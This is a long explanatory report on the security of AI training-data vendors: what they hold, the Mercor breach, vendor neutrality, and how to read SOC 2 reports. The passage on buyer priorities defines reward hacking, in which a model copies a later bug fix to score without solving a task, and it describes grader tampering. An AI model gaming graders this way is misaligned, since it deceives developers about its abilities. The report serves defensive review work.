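# Security and audit requirements for AI data vendors: provenance, access to unreleased models, and the limits of SOC 2

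## What AI data vendors do and what they hold

A data vendor is an outside firm that supplies an AI developer with training data, graded tasks, simulated workspaces or human feedback. Most of the people who produce or judge this material are contractors paid by the hour or by the task. The biggest buyers are the labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Makers of AI products, large enterprises and governments also buy from vendors. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market That Makes LLMs* puts outside spending on such data at about $9.3 billion in 2026, which Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* describes as an indicative figure.

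### What labs buy, and why they do not make all of it themselves

Preference judgments are the older product. A contractor reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, or scores a single answer, and the lab trains the model towards the answers people preferred. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who do this work, chatbots trained this way learned to sound clever faster than they became reliable.

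Labs have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with a checkable result. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, describe the process: the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the lab uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For code, the grader can be a program that runs the model's work and checks whether it passes. A slide deck or a financial analysis has no such test. A speaker on *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, likens a model checking its own slides to a person grading their own homework.

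Labs pay professionals to write rubrics, the criteria for scoring a model's answers. A second model can then apply each rubric thousands of times. A rubric for a legal memo might award points for naming the right regulator and deduct them for citing an invented precedent. A rival that read a few hundred of these rubrics would learn which professions a lab is working on and where its model still fails.

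An RL environment is a simulated workspace with tasks and automatic grading. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model works in a copy of a spreadsheet program and must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the output with a reference solution. One such environment can contain hundreds of tasks. Labs also hire experts for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find what makes it misbehave. Kim's *Mercor* lists red-teaming alongside preference data and environments.

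Licensed data is different because it exists before the lab asks for it. Rights holders and marketplaces sell access to it, and the buyer needs them to provide its provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who made it, with what rights and tools, and what anyone has done to it since.

Labs could do more of this in-house, and Barber and Denain heard that they increasingly do. A lab that builds its own tasks avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities confidential, while a lab that buys accepts some disclosure, mostly in return for faster staffing. As one founder said of the vendors, "They have the guys." In Asplund's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White says that labs with their own pools of annotators still buy, for a second opinion or for a group of people they lack. White has a service to sell, but one vendor's revenue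 also suggests that labs are still buying. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites press coverage of a company financial document that put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers.

### The kinds of vendor

Expert marketplaces recruit and vet specialists, then place them on projects. The best-known is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring platform. Its customers in April 2026 included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), and investors valued it at $20 billion that November (CNA, 2026, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*). Handshake does similar work, drawing on a network of universities. Because a marketplace interviews many more people than it places, its largest holding is personal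 data.

Managed services such as Surge, Turing and Scale AI run a whole project, including quality control, and deliver finished data, so they need a fuller account of what the lab wants. Prolific also runs a self-serve platform, where a lab chooses participants and launches studies itself, often through a direct software connection to its own systems. Environment start-ups build the simulated workspaces. They probably hold few copies of passports but a lot of valuable code, including the graders.

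These labels now overlap. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all sell environments, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, an environment start-up. A reviewer therefore learns little from a vendor's category and has to ask what a given project puts on the vendor's systems. The reviewer also needs to know who the vendor's other clients are, because vendors serve competing labs at the same time and one intrusion can expose several of them. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as customers as well.

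### From lab to contractor and back

A job begins when the lab describes what it wants, and the vendor turns that description into instructions for people who have never met the client. Mercor's *Write Great Instructions* advises project leads to show examples of good, bad and borderline submissions, and to include a rubric for reviewers to score the contractors' work. It also recommends showing the rubric to every expert on the project. This makes sense for quality, but it makes secrecy harder because everyone who does the work has to read what the client counts as good.

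Job adverts reveal a little more. Mercor's *Technical Reviewer* advert says the work is reviewing how RL environments are benchmarked, but identifies the client only as "a leading AI lab". Often the secret worth protecting is which client the work is for.

凤凰网's feature follows one contractor, under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer asked her about her résumé over video. Weeks later she received an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might put to a chatbot, composing ideal answers, and listing in detail what made each answer ideal. One task took hours. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and they cancelled the project within days.

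Her next job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. A vendor may therefore hold conversations from a lab's customers. Reviewers can easily overlook this data because nobody at the vendor produced it.

Some of this work runs on the vendor's software. In Mercor's RL Studio, a task consists of a prompt, any inputs and the evaluation criteria, so each record contains both the question and the way to score it. Mercor's *RL Studio (RLS)* explains that contractors claim or create tasks one at a time, submit them, and find the reviewer's feedback attached. Other work runs on the lab's systems. Mercor (2026) wrote that many of its customers operate on their own platforms, and that this limited what a breach could reach. Mercor had an interest in stressing this, but the distinction is real, and a security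 reviewer should establish whose systems each project uses. Even when work runs on the lab's systems, the vendor may still hold project information, since the onboarding document described in Mercor's *Getting Started* contains chat links, team contacts and set-up instructions.

Before delivery, someone has to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Measuring the pass rate requires running a model, and the most informative one is the model the lab is about to train.

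Here a vendor may come into contact with a model snapshot, which is a saved version of a model from one point in its training and is often unreleased. The vendor normally sends prompts and receives answers through an interface, and does not hold the model's weights. An intruder at the vendor would ordinarily gain the answers and the means to request more, but not the ability to copy the model.

### What the work leaves behind

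Of the data vendors hold, contractors' records cover the most people. Mercor lists résumés, interview video and audio with transcripts, background-check results, login credentials, and payment and tax details. Under Mercor's *ID Verification*, contractors also submit a government identity document and a short selfie video, usually again with each new offer. Some platforms collect more. Under Meridial's *Privacy Policy*, the contractor's camera may collect facial geometry and eye-tracking data during the work.

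The number of people working for a vendor is a poor guide to how many files it holds. Mercor counts nearly five million experts but reports about 30,000 people working on its platform in a week. The rest include people who applied once and never earned anything.

Much of this data is also held by fourth parties, the vendor's own suppliers, with which the lab has no contract. Persona, an identity-checking company, processes documents and selfies for Mercor on its own infrastructure, and Handshake's *Getting Started* sends people to Persona too. Mercor's *Background Check* names two screening firms, Certn and Zinc, and its *Time Tracking Pay* names Stripe and Wise for payment. According to Mercor's *Account Security Conduct*, a third-party program called Insightful takes periodic screenshots while the contractor works. The screenshots are kept to verify hours, but if a lab's task is on the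 screen, they presumably contain the lab's material as well.

A leak of these files harms the contractors first. Banks can issue new account numbers and governments can issue new passports, but tax numbers rarely change and contractors can't replace their faces. In March 2026, attackers broke into Mercor through software it trusted, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) offered contractors 24 months of credit monitoring and explained how to freeze a credit file. Those measures guard against loans taken out in a contractor's name, but they don't prevent a fraudster from using a recording to imitate the contractor's voice or face.

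Deleting data in advance works better, but it has limits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* notes that Illinois imposes retention and deletion duties on employers who use AI to analyse video interviews. However, Mercor warns contractors that deleting an account does not remove their data from companies that have already seen it.

An intruder who can alter the same files could change payment details to divert wages, which the vendor could repay. The intruder could also swap an identity record so that an impostor works as a vetted physician, and the lab would train on the impostor's judgments until somebody noticed.

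Leaks of a lab's instructions, rubrics and project names harm the lab, and they cannot be undone once a competitor has read the material. The harm is limited, though, because vendors often do not know whether a lab uses their work for RL, worked examples or testing. Their files therefore reveal more about what the lab is aiming for than about how it trains. The information also loses value as the lab moves on to other tasks.

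A leak makes finished data less valuable because the data is no longer exclusive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the lab meant to use the tasks as a test, later models may be trained on the answers, which would make their scores much less meaningful. Leaking red-team results is worse because they are in effect a list of attacks that worked.

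For finished data, tampering may well be the more serious threat. Above all, labs want a grader to give high scores only when the model has solved the task. If someone secretly alters the grader, it rewards something else, and the model learns that instead. A lab that discovers the tampering before training can discard the batch, but afterwards it may have to return to an earlier snapshot and retrain, provided that the provenance records still show where each task came from. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing per task during RL training, so a corrupted task can waste more than its purchase price.

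Stolen credentials are the easiest loss to repair and the one that spreads fastest. A vendor can cancel a password or an access key in minutes, but until it does, an intruder may use it to open any of the stores above. Cancelling it does not recover what the intruder has already copied, which may include answers from an unreleased model.

### An inventory for an invented vendor

Suppose a vendor called Tarnholm Data has 2,000 contractors and three lab clients. It accepts one applicant in twenty, so 40,000 people have taken its video interview. That rate is lenient, since Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2%. Lab A's contractors work on Lab A's own platform. Lab B's contractors work on Tarnholm's platform, and their work includes rating real user conversations. Lab C buys environments and lets Tarnholm test them against an unreleased model snapshot.

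Tarnholm will probably offer the reviewer a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, judged against criteria of the American Institute of CPAs. People often call it a certification, but it is formally an attestation. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The reviewer draws up the page below first, because without it the reviewer can't tell whether the controls in the report cover the things that matter.

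| What Tarnholm holds | Where it sits | Harm from a leak | Harm from tampering | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview recordings of 40,000 applicants | Tarnholm's cloud storage | Applicants: imitation of face and voice | Labs: an impostor passes as an expert | Leak: no |
| Identity documents and selfie videos of 2,000 contractors | Identity-checking firm; copies at Tarnholm unknown | Contractors: identity theft | Labs: work from people nobody vetted | Document: yes. Face: no |
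| Tax numbers and bank details | Payment firm; Tarnholm's accounts | Contractors: fraud | Contractors: stolen wages | Bank details and wages: yes. Tax number: rarely |
| Desktop screenshots | Monitoring firm | Contractors: loss of privacy. Labs: exposed tasks | Contractors: disputes over hours | Leak: no. Pay: yes |
| Instructions, rubrics and project names, all three labs | Tarnholm's documents and chat, even for Lab A | Labs: rivals learn their training aims | Labs: data made to the wrong standard | Leak: no. Tampering: yes, before training |
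| User conversations from Lab B | Tarnholm's platform | Lab B's users: loss of privacy | Lab B: misleading ratings | Leak: no |
| Finished tasks, environments and graders for Labs B and C | Tarnholm's platform and code store | Labs: lost exclusivity, spoiled tests | Labs: a model learns the wrong behaviour | Leak: no. Tampering: cheap before training, costly after |
| Provenance records | Tarnholm's database | Contractors: names tied to confidential work | Labs: no way to find and remove bad data | Tampering: yes, from a clean backup |
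| Passwords, cloud keys and the key to Lab C's snapshot | Password store; possibly staff laptops | Lab C: outsiders query the model. Everyone: access to the rows above | Labs: changes made under a trusted name | Keys: yes. Copied answers: no |

Tarnholm should be asked straight away whether it keeps copies of identity documents after the checking firm has finished with them, and why it still has recordings of the 38,000 applicants it turned down. If it has no good reason to keep these records, deleting them would remove most of the first row at almost no cost.

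## What labs look for in a data vendor, and where security ranks

Most public evidence on how labs choose a data vendor concerns the data, and very little concerns the vendor's security. The most detailed evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people, half by call in early 2026 and the rest in writing. Some interviewees worked at "neolabs", newer model developers such as Cursor. Barber and Denain do not say how many of the 18 were buyers. Most of the people they quote are start-up founders or researchers at newer labs, so the largest customers are probably under-represented.

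### What buyers want from a task

The interviewees put robustness against reward hacking first. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, the model may find a later version of the code and copy the bug fix from it. One neolab researcher called robustness "the minimum," and a founder said it takes many rounds of checking to achieve it. The same checks would probably catch some deliberate tampering with a grader, since tampering also produces high scores for unsolved tasks, but they don't keep the tasks confidential.

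Difficulty also mattered. A task that a model fails on every attempt may be hard or impossible, so one founder wanted a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer before anyone trained on it. A lab might also discard a task once its model passes about 70% of the time. The right difficulty therefore rises as the model improves, and a vendor can keep up only if the lab keeps revealing what the model can do, either directly or through a model snapshot.

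The third concern was maintaining quality as output grew. One founder called this the main bottleneck and said that finding experts is easier than managing them. A neolab researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were using language models to do the work.

These priorities don't include any security certification, but Barber and Denain asked what makes a good environment, and a buyer can answer that fully without considering the supplier's passwords or background checks. Confidentiality comes up elsewhere in the interviews as a reason for labs to build their own tasks.

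The sums are large enough to justify a security review. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and one neolab researcher had seen them at $300,000 to $500,000. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, while $20,000 is possible but rare. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited by Barber and Denain. One interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies, which implies that it spent several million dollars on those alone.

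The four- to fivefold premium for exclusive deals probably compensates vendors for lost sales more than it reflects what labs will pay for secrecy. A vendor that could have sold the same task to four or five labs has to charge a single buyer about that many times as much to earn the same revenue.

### Who makes the choice

Researchers seem to have a large say in which vendors a lab chooses. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's overview of the market, ties vendor selection to "research impact rather than procurement formalities". Wing has an interest in start-ups that win on research, but Kourabi and Patel also report that researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind have driven purchases of environments. A researcher can judge a grader in an afternoon but may not know how to judge a vendor's access controls, so the lab may not ask about them if nobody else has to approve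 the purchase.

According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all the environment companies are at the seed stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Such a company may be too new to have completed the months of testing behind a SOC 2 Type II report. If a lab requires the report, it excludes some of the vendors its researchers most want, but if it waives the requirement, it relies on a handful of engineers to protect information about its training aims. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic is often the first customer of such companies, so it must face this choice regularly.

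Larger vendors have a different difficulty. Prolific's White told Asplund that labs stay because of direct software integration, quality, transparency and speed. She also said that a customer could launch a study and get data the same day, without long negotiations over scope. That schedule leaves no time for a security review of each study, so a lab would have to review the platform once, beforehand, and decide what its staff may put on it.

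### What wider surveys add

Two surveys of business buyers give percentages. LXT's *The ROI of High-Quality AI Training Data 2025* (2025) surveyed 200 senior decision-makers, two-thirds of them top executives, at US organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue and more than 500 employees. LXT reports that 80% prioritise high-quality, accurate data, nearly half need subject experts to label it, and 59% rely on external providers. Its published summary gives no figure for security.

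LXT, which sells training data, surveyed companies on how they measure the return on such data. The most common answers were a higher success rate for AI programmes (55%), happier customers (54%), more efficient operations (54%) and growing revenue (53%). Nobody would expect a vendor's security to appear in a list of returns. The survey supports the claim that large companies value good data and often buy it, but it does not measure how they weigh a supplier's security.

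Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports a survey of 876 decision-makers on their criteria for selecting AI vendors. Expertise and experience with AI ranked first at 52%, data handling and privacy controls second at 51%, and price third at 45%. Deployment and support drew 43%, and expertise in regulatory compliance only 17%. Futurum sells market research, and the press release with these numbers also promotes two of its reports.

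The release dates from June 2025, but those two reports cover the second half of 2024, so the respondents probably answered then. Respondents could choose several criteria, since the nine percentages add up to 358%, and the figures don't show how any one person ranked them. With a sample of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about three points even if Futurum drew the sample at random, so expertise and data handling are tied.

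Futurum's result is still weak evidence about labs, mainly because the data flows the other way. A bank that buys an AI product gives the seller its customers' records, so it asks how the seller will protect them. A lab that buys training data mostly receives information, though it also gives the vendor a rubric, a project name and perhaps access to a model snapshot. The person signing the lab's contract may treat it as an ordinary purchase and miss a risk that a bank's privacy lawyers would probably spot at once.

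No one appears to have published a survey of labs on how they weigh security, provenance or SOC 2 when choosing a data vendor. Slator sells a market report that covers seven things frontier labs need from their suppliers and includes the labs' own perspectives, but the report's public description does not name the seven.

### Why a requirement can go unmentioned

Labs may still care about security even if it doesn't decide which vendor they choose. Suppose a lab considers only vendors with a SOC 2 report, and five make the shortlist. If asked later what decided the choice, the buyer will name quality, speed or price, because the five differed on those. The report mattered earlier, when the lab ruled out vendors without one. Digital Divide Data, which sells data services, calls SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, "baseline signals", as a seller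 would if every serious competitor had them.

The silence would be the same if labs never asked about security. Futurum's 17% for regulatory expertise was ambiguous in the same way, and Futurum suggested both that buyers might handle regulation by other means and that they might not appreciate how complicated it is. It would be useful to survey labs on how many vendors they turned away on security grounds in the past year, at what stage, and whether anyone overruled the decision, since nobody has published those numbers.

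Labs' actions are better evidence of how much they value security than the criteria they list for vendors. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of the 2026 breach, reportedly out of concern that the intruders had exposed secrets about how labs develop their models. So at least one large buyer cared enough about confidentiality to interrupt its own supply of data. However, the pause doesn't show how carefully Meta had checked Mercor before the breach.

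### Buying what nobody can safely show

Even a careful buyer can't judge the quality of training data without examining it, but examining it allows the buyer to copy it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls this the verification paradox. For example, a buyer who reads a thousand tasks before deciding whether to purchase them can keep all of them.

Sellers naturally respond by showing very little, which harms honest sellers most. Suppose a sound task costs $1,200 to make and is worth $1,800 to a lab, while a careless one costs $200 to make and is worth nothing. If half the tasks on offer are careless and the lab can't tell which, the average task is worth $900 to it, and it will pay no more than that. Careful vendors can't cover their costs at that price and leave the market, while careless vendors still profit and stay, so the average task gets worse,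 a process economists call adverse selection.

A lab can buy a small pilot to check a vendor's tasks before the vendor reveals all of them. Suppose Tarnholm Data, the invented vendor with three lab clients, offers Lab C 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and 5% of them are broken. Lab C first buys 50 for $50,000. If it picks them at random and can recognise a broken task, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Without the pilot, the lab might train on all 250 broken tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, that would waste $600,000 on top of what the lab paid for them. The pilot also limits Tarnholm's risk, because Lab C sees only 50 of its tasks.

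The weak point is the random selection. Tarnholm will be tempted to assign its best people to the pilot, and the interviewees complained that quality slips as volume grows. A lab can reduce the problem by also sampling later batches and keeping the right to reject them.

A lab can learn some of what a pilot misses from a vendor's reputation. White told Asplund that quality problems could once take months to detect but model builders now notice them much earlier, so a vendor that cuts corners should lose work sooner. But a vendor with poor access controls can deliver excellent tasks for years, and neither the pilot nor the training run will reveal the weakness. A clean security history may only mean that nobody has attacked the vendor yet, or that an attack went unnoticed.

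Attestations matter in large part because a vendor can't sensibly send every prospective client a full account of its defences, which would help an attacker and would contain other clients' names. An accountant can examine the defences on behalf of all these clients and report an opinion. The lab then has to trust the accountant's choice of what to examine, which it can only partly check.

Because data can be copied, theft from a vendor is also very damaging commercially. Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data taken from Mercor, which was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Outsiders don't know how much finished work the stolen files contained, but if it was even a few days' worth, a buyer would have paid less for it than Mercor paid for the labour.

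Even by reading every line of a dataset, a lab can't learn whether the seller had the right to sell it or whether the people in it consented. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this further limit of inspection legal opacity. For licensed data, a record of those rights and consents is part of the product. Slator's *The Data Industry Making LLMs Ready for the Real World* lists provenance and legal clarity among the things that make rights holders' content valuable.

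Provenance can also affect quality. In *State of Data*, a conference talk on the data market, Cai (2026) distinguishes records of real work, such as a programmer's actual changes to a codebase, from examples that experts invent. He alleges that suppliers routinely sell invented examples as real work. He offers no figures, and he builds evaluations for a living, so he gains if buyers distrust the data they're sold. Still, a convincing imitation would be hard to detect by reading it, so a lab paying extra for real work has good reason to ask for documentation of where the data came from.

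### Spreading the work

Labs also protect themselves by not relying on any one vendor. Cai says they insist on 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt any single supplier can grow without getting worse. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to push prices down, while OpenAI spends more in total but buys from a smaller group.

Using many vendors makes sense for quality, but its effect on security is mixed. Suppose each vendor has a 3% chance of a serious breach in a given year and breaches are independent. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. A lab with 25 vendors then has a 53% chance of at least one breach, compared with 3% for a lab with one vendor. If the lab divides its work evenly among the 25, each breach exposes only a twenty-fifth of its material, so the expected loss is the same in both cases. Breaches are more frequent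 but smaller, a tradeoff most security teams would probably accept.

The trade-off gets worse if the extra vendors are weaker than the first, as 20-person start-ups may well be, or if many of them depend on the same software. It also fails if the lab sends every vendor the same briefing, because the briefing is then only as secure as the least secure of the 25 vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic has built a platform to manage its many suppliers and requires them to use particular frameworks for isolating environments in most domains. They present this as a matter of efficiency. A common technical set-up should also be easier to review than a dozen different ones, though a flaw in it would affect everyone who uses it.

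### Neutrality between rival labs

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which until then had been one of the largest suppliers to Meta's competitors. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) puts the price at $14.3 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI continue working Scale AI despite Meta's deal CFO says* (2025) reports that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board, and said he would take a few employees with him.

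The customers reacted within days. The Star's *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report citing unnamed sources, said Google planned to leave and Microsoft and xAI were backing away. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, when Scale's revenue was $870 million. heise online's *After Meta entry* reports that Google had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but less than a week later Fortune reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out.

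Customers feared that Meta would learn what its rivals were building. Scale replied that it was committed to protecting customer data, and it may well have been. Even so, a SOC 2 report could not have settled the matter. An accountant can confirm that Scale restricts who may open a client's files, but customers worried about who would now direct the people with that access.

Concern about neutrality was only one reason customers left Scale. The same Reuters report says OpenAI had decided to pull back several months before the deal, and Kourabi and Patel write that work was already moving to vendors such as Surge. White told Asplund that many customers left over Scale's independence, but White runs operations at a company that picked up some of the business. Still, Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026 several labs had mostly stopped contracting Scale to keep Meta from getting access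 to the data they most wanted. Quality problems alone would hardly explain why so many customers left in the same month.

Competitors saw an opportunity, and Turing published a page titled "Turing Is Switzerland" in which it promised to remain independent by design. Independence here means only that no lab owns the vendor, which doesn't guarantee that the vendor keeps its clients' work separate. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. A US client might dislike that even if it considers Surge neutral.

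A reviewer should ask who owns the vendor, who sits on its board, what information investors may demand, and whether the lab will hear about a sale before it happens. Ownership can change in a week, as it did at Scale, so the reviewer should ask these questions again during the contract. The reviewer should also ask whether the same managers run projects for competing labs, and whether a contractor who finishes a rubric for one lab can start on a rival's right away.

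### Bringing the work in-house

A lab that is not satisfied with these assurances can do more of the work itself. Barber and Denain cite confidentiality and cost as reasons to do so, and add that labs already have the experts in fields such as AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it was founded.

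OpenAI processes contractors' work on its own private platform, Feather, so a vendor can supply the experts without storing the finished tasks.

Doing the work in-house leaves some of the exposure in place. Someone still has to write the rubrics, and the lab's own contractors read the same instructions a vendor's contractors would. The lab must also store and protect the identity documents, tax numbers and interview recordings that the vendor would otherwise have kept, including those of people who may work for it for only a few weeks.

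## How to read a SOC 2 Type II report

A vendor writes most of its own SOC 2 report. Its managers choose the system the report will cover, describe it, list the controls that protect it, and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. An independent accountant, called the service auditor, then examines the description and controls and gives an opinion on both.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) publishes two sets of criteria for SOC 2 reports. The vendor's managers follow AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) when they describe the system, and the auditor judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria. Both sets let the vendor choose its own controls. The Trust Services Criteria state the outcomes those controls should achieve, such as removing credentials from people who no longer need them.

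The vendor also has a large say in what the audit measures it against. KPMG, an accounting firm, advises companies planning a report to list the systems they want evaluated and to pick criteria based on what they have promised clients. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a company's objectives in a SOC 2 examination are its commitments to customers and the requirements for its system. Some of those commitments may apply to only one customer. Suppose Lab B, a client of the invented vendor Tarnholm Data, negotiated a promise that Tarnholm would delete each project's rubrics 30 days after the project ends. The auditor may never have looked at that promise, because the vendor's managers write the report's system description for the common needs of many readers and can leave out terms that only one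 client negotiated.

A Type II report gives the auditor's opinion on how the controls worked over the period and, unlike a Type I report, lists the auditor's tests and their results. Some companies hand out a SOC 3 report, which includes the opinion but leaves out the tests. A reviewer who receives one should ask for a SOC 2 Type II report instead.

Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to customers, prospective customers and a few similar groups, so most never become public. Three that did are useful for practice, although none comes from a data vendor:

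- METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report on the platform where METR runs its evaluations. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff that assesses catastrophic risks from AI systems' autonomous capabilities.
- QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2026) is a Type II report on software for designing materials.
- Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a Type II report on a service that lets shoppers lease goods and then own them.

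METR is the closest to a data vendor because it holds sensitive data for outside partners, including the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models.

### The five categories

Security is the only compulsory category. It covers protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage to systems. The AICPA's common criteria, CC1 to CC9, are enough to assess it. Each of the other four categories adds its own criteria.

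Confidentiality covers information the holder must restrict, from receipt to disposal. At a data vendor this would include rubrics, project names and finished tasks. Privacy applies only to personal information, such as contractors' passports and interview recordings, and includes how long the company keeps it. Processing integrity means that a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. This could matter for graders, but the AICPA notes that companies usually address it for only one system or function, so the reviewer has to check which one. Availability means the system is up when customers need it. It is probably the least important of the five for a lab that receives its data in batches.

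A data vendor's report should cover security, confidentiality and privacy. Under security alone, an auditor would have little reason to ask why Tarnholm still keeps interview recordings of the 38,000 applicants it rejected. METR and QuesTek chose security only, while Prog Leasing chose all five categories. In Prog Leasing's report, the security tests fill about 130 pages and the other four categories add about 30, including three for confidentiality. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but they suggest that a vendor with a security report could add confidentiality without starting again.

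Each criterion also comes with points of focus, which are examples of what a company might consider in meeting it. Companies don't have to address every one. Recent reports mention "Revised Points of Focus—2022", but the categories and criteria themselves haven't changed since 2017, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023). According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), one revision encourages companies to control access for contractors, suppliers and software accounts as well as employees. Contractors may hold most of the accounts at a data vendor, so the reviewer should check that the vendor followed this optional guidance.

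### The security criteria to read most closely

CC6 covers logical access, meaning access to systems and data through accounts and passwords. A company has to authorise users before giving them credentials, match their access to their role, and remove it when they no longer need it. KPMG (2024) found that system-access controls made up 8% of the controls in the reports it studied but 17% of the exceptions, the cases in which a control did not work as described. Managing access is harder for data vendors than for most companies because their contractors move between projects within days. The reviewer should ask whether contractors lose access to a lab's material when the project ends or only when they leave the vendor.

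CC7 covers monitoring and incident response. METR lists an intrusion detection system, a tool for searching logs, and alerts for activity above a set threshold. It helps to ask whether anyone at a data vendor would notice a single contractor account opening every task in a project overnight.

CC8, the change management criterion, applies to changes in "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", so a vendor could include its tasks and graders. METR lists controls only for software and infrastructure, which makes sense for METR, but a data vendor that copied them would leave out the tasks and graders it sells. A lab should find out whether one person at the vendor can change a grader without a second person's approval.

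CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its suppliers. METR keeps an inventory of critical suppliers, sets security requirements for them, and reviews them at least once a year. A data vendor's inventory should include the firms that check identities, pay contractors and take screenshots.

### The opinion

The place to start is the paragraph headed "Opinion" in the auditor's letter, which is only a few pages long. METR's auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the description fairly presented the platform and that the controls were suitably designed, both "in all material respects". This is an unqualified, or clean, opinion. QuesTek's letter has a third conclusion, that the controls operated effectively throughout the period. A report without this third conclusion is a Type I report, even if the vendor called it Type II.

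An auditor who finds a serious but contained problem issues a qualified opinion, stating that the conclusions hold except for a named matter. If the problems are serious and widespread, the auditor issues an adverse opinion. A disclaimer means the auditor didn't have enough evidence to form an opinion.

A qualified opinion needn't rule a vendor out. If the failure concerned backups, a lab that keeps its own copies of delivered tasks may not mind much. If it concerned contractor accounts, the lab should probably wait for evidence that the vendor has fixed the problem before sending anything confidential.

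Even a clean opinion comes with conditions. METR's auditor wrote that the design would be adequate if METR's controls operated effectively and if Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the platform, carried out the controls it is responsible for. The auditor didn't test either condition. A reader also can't tell from the opinion how far to trust the auditor.

### The period, and what has happened since

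The cover of a Type II report gives the dates it covers. Windsor Group AG's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) covers three months, from 20 February to 20 May 2026. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six months, and QuesTek and Prog Leasing each chose a full year. A short period is reasonable for a vendor's first report, but it gives the auditor less to examine. In three months, a quarterly control may run only once, and an annual incident response drill may not happen at all.

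The reviewer should also compare the dates of the audit period with those in the previous report. If a vendor had its controls tested only from January to March each year, the reports would not cover the other nine months.

The audit period has ended by the time a customer reads the report. Prog Leasing's auditor signed 23 days after the period ended, and QuesTek's signed after 103 days. For METR, 137 days passed between the examination date of 1 August 2025 and the auditor's signature on 16 December, long enough that a young data vendor could double its workforce.

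In a note on events after the examination date, METR reports that its main internal service had moved from an older platform, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. But Inspect Action is also the platform named in the report's title, and METR's description of it includes a Vivaria database. A lab would want to ask METR which platform ran most of its evaluations on 1 August, and whether the same controls protect the one now in use.

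Vendors often cover the time since the audit period ended with a bridge letter, in which managers state that nothing important has changed. The auditor has not checked that statement. A SOC logo on the vendor's website is even less help. Automation Consultants' report includes an AICPA notice that allows a company to use the logo for 12 months from the date of its report. The audit period ended on 1 October 2025 and the report is dated 10 December, so the company could display the logo until December 2026, more than 14 months after the last day covered.

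### The boundary

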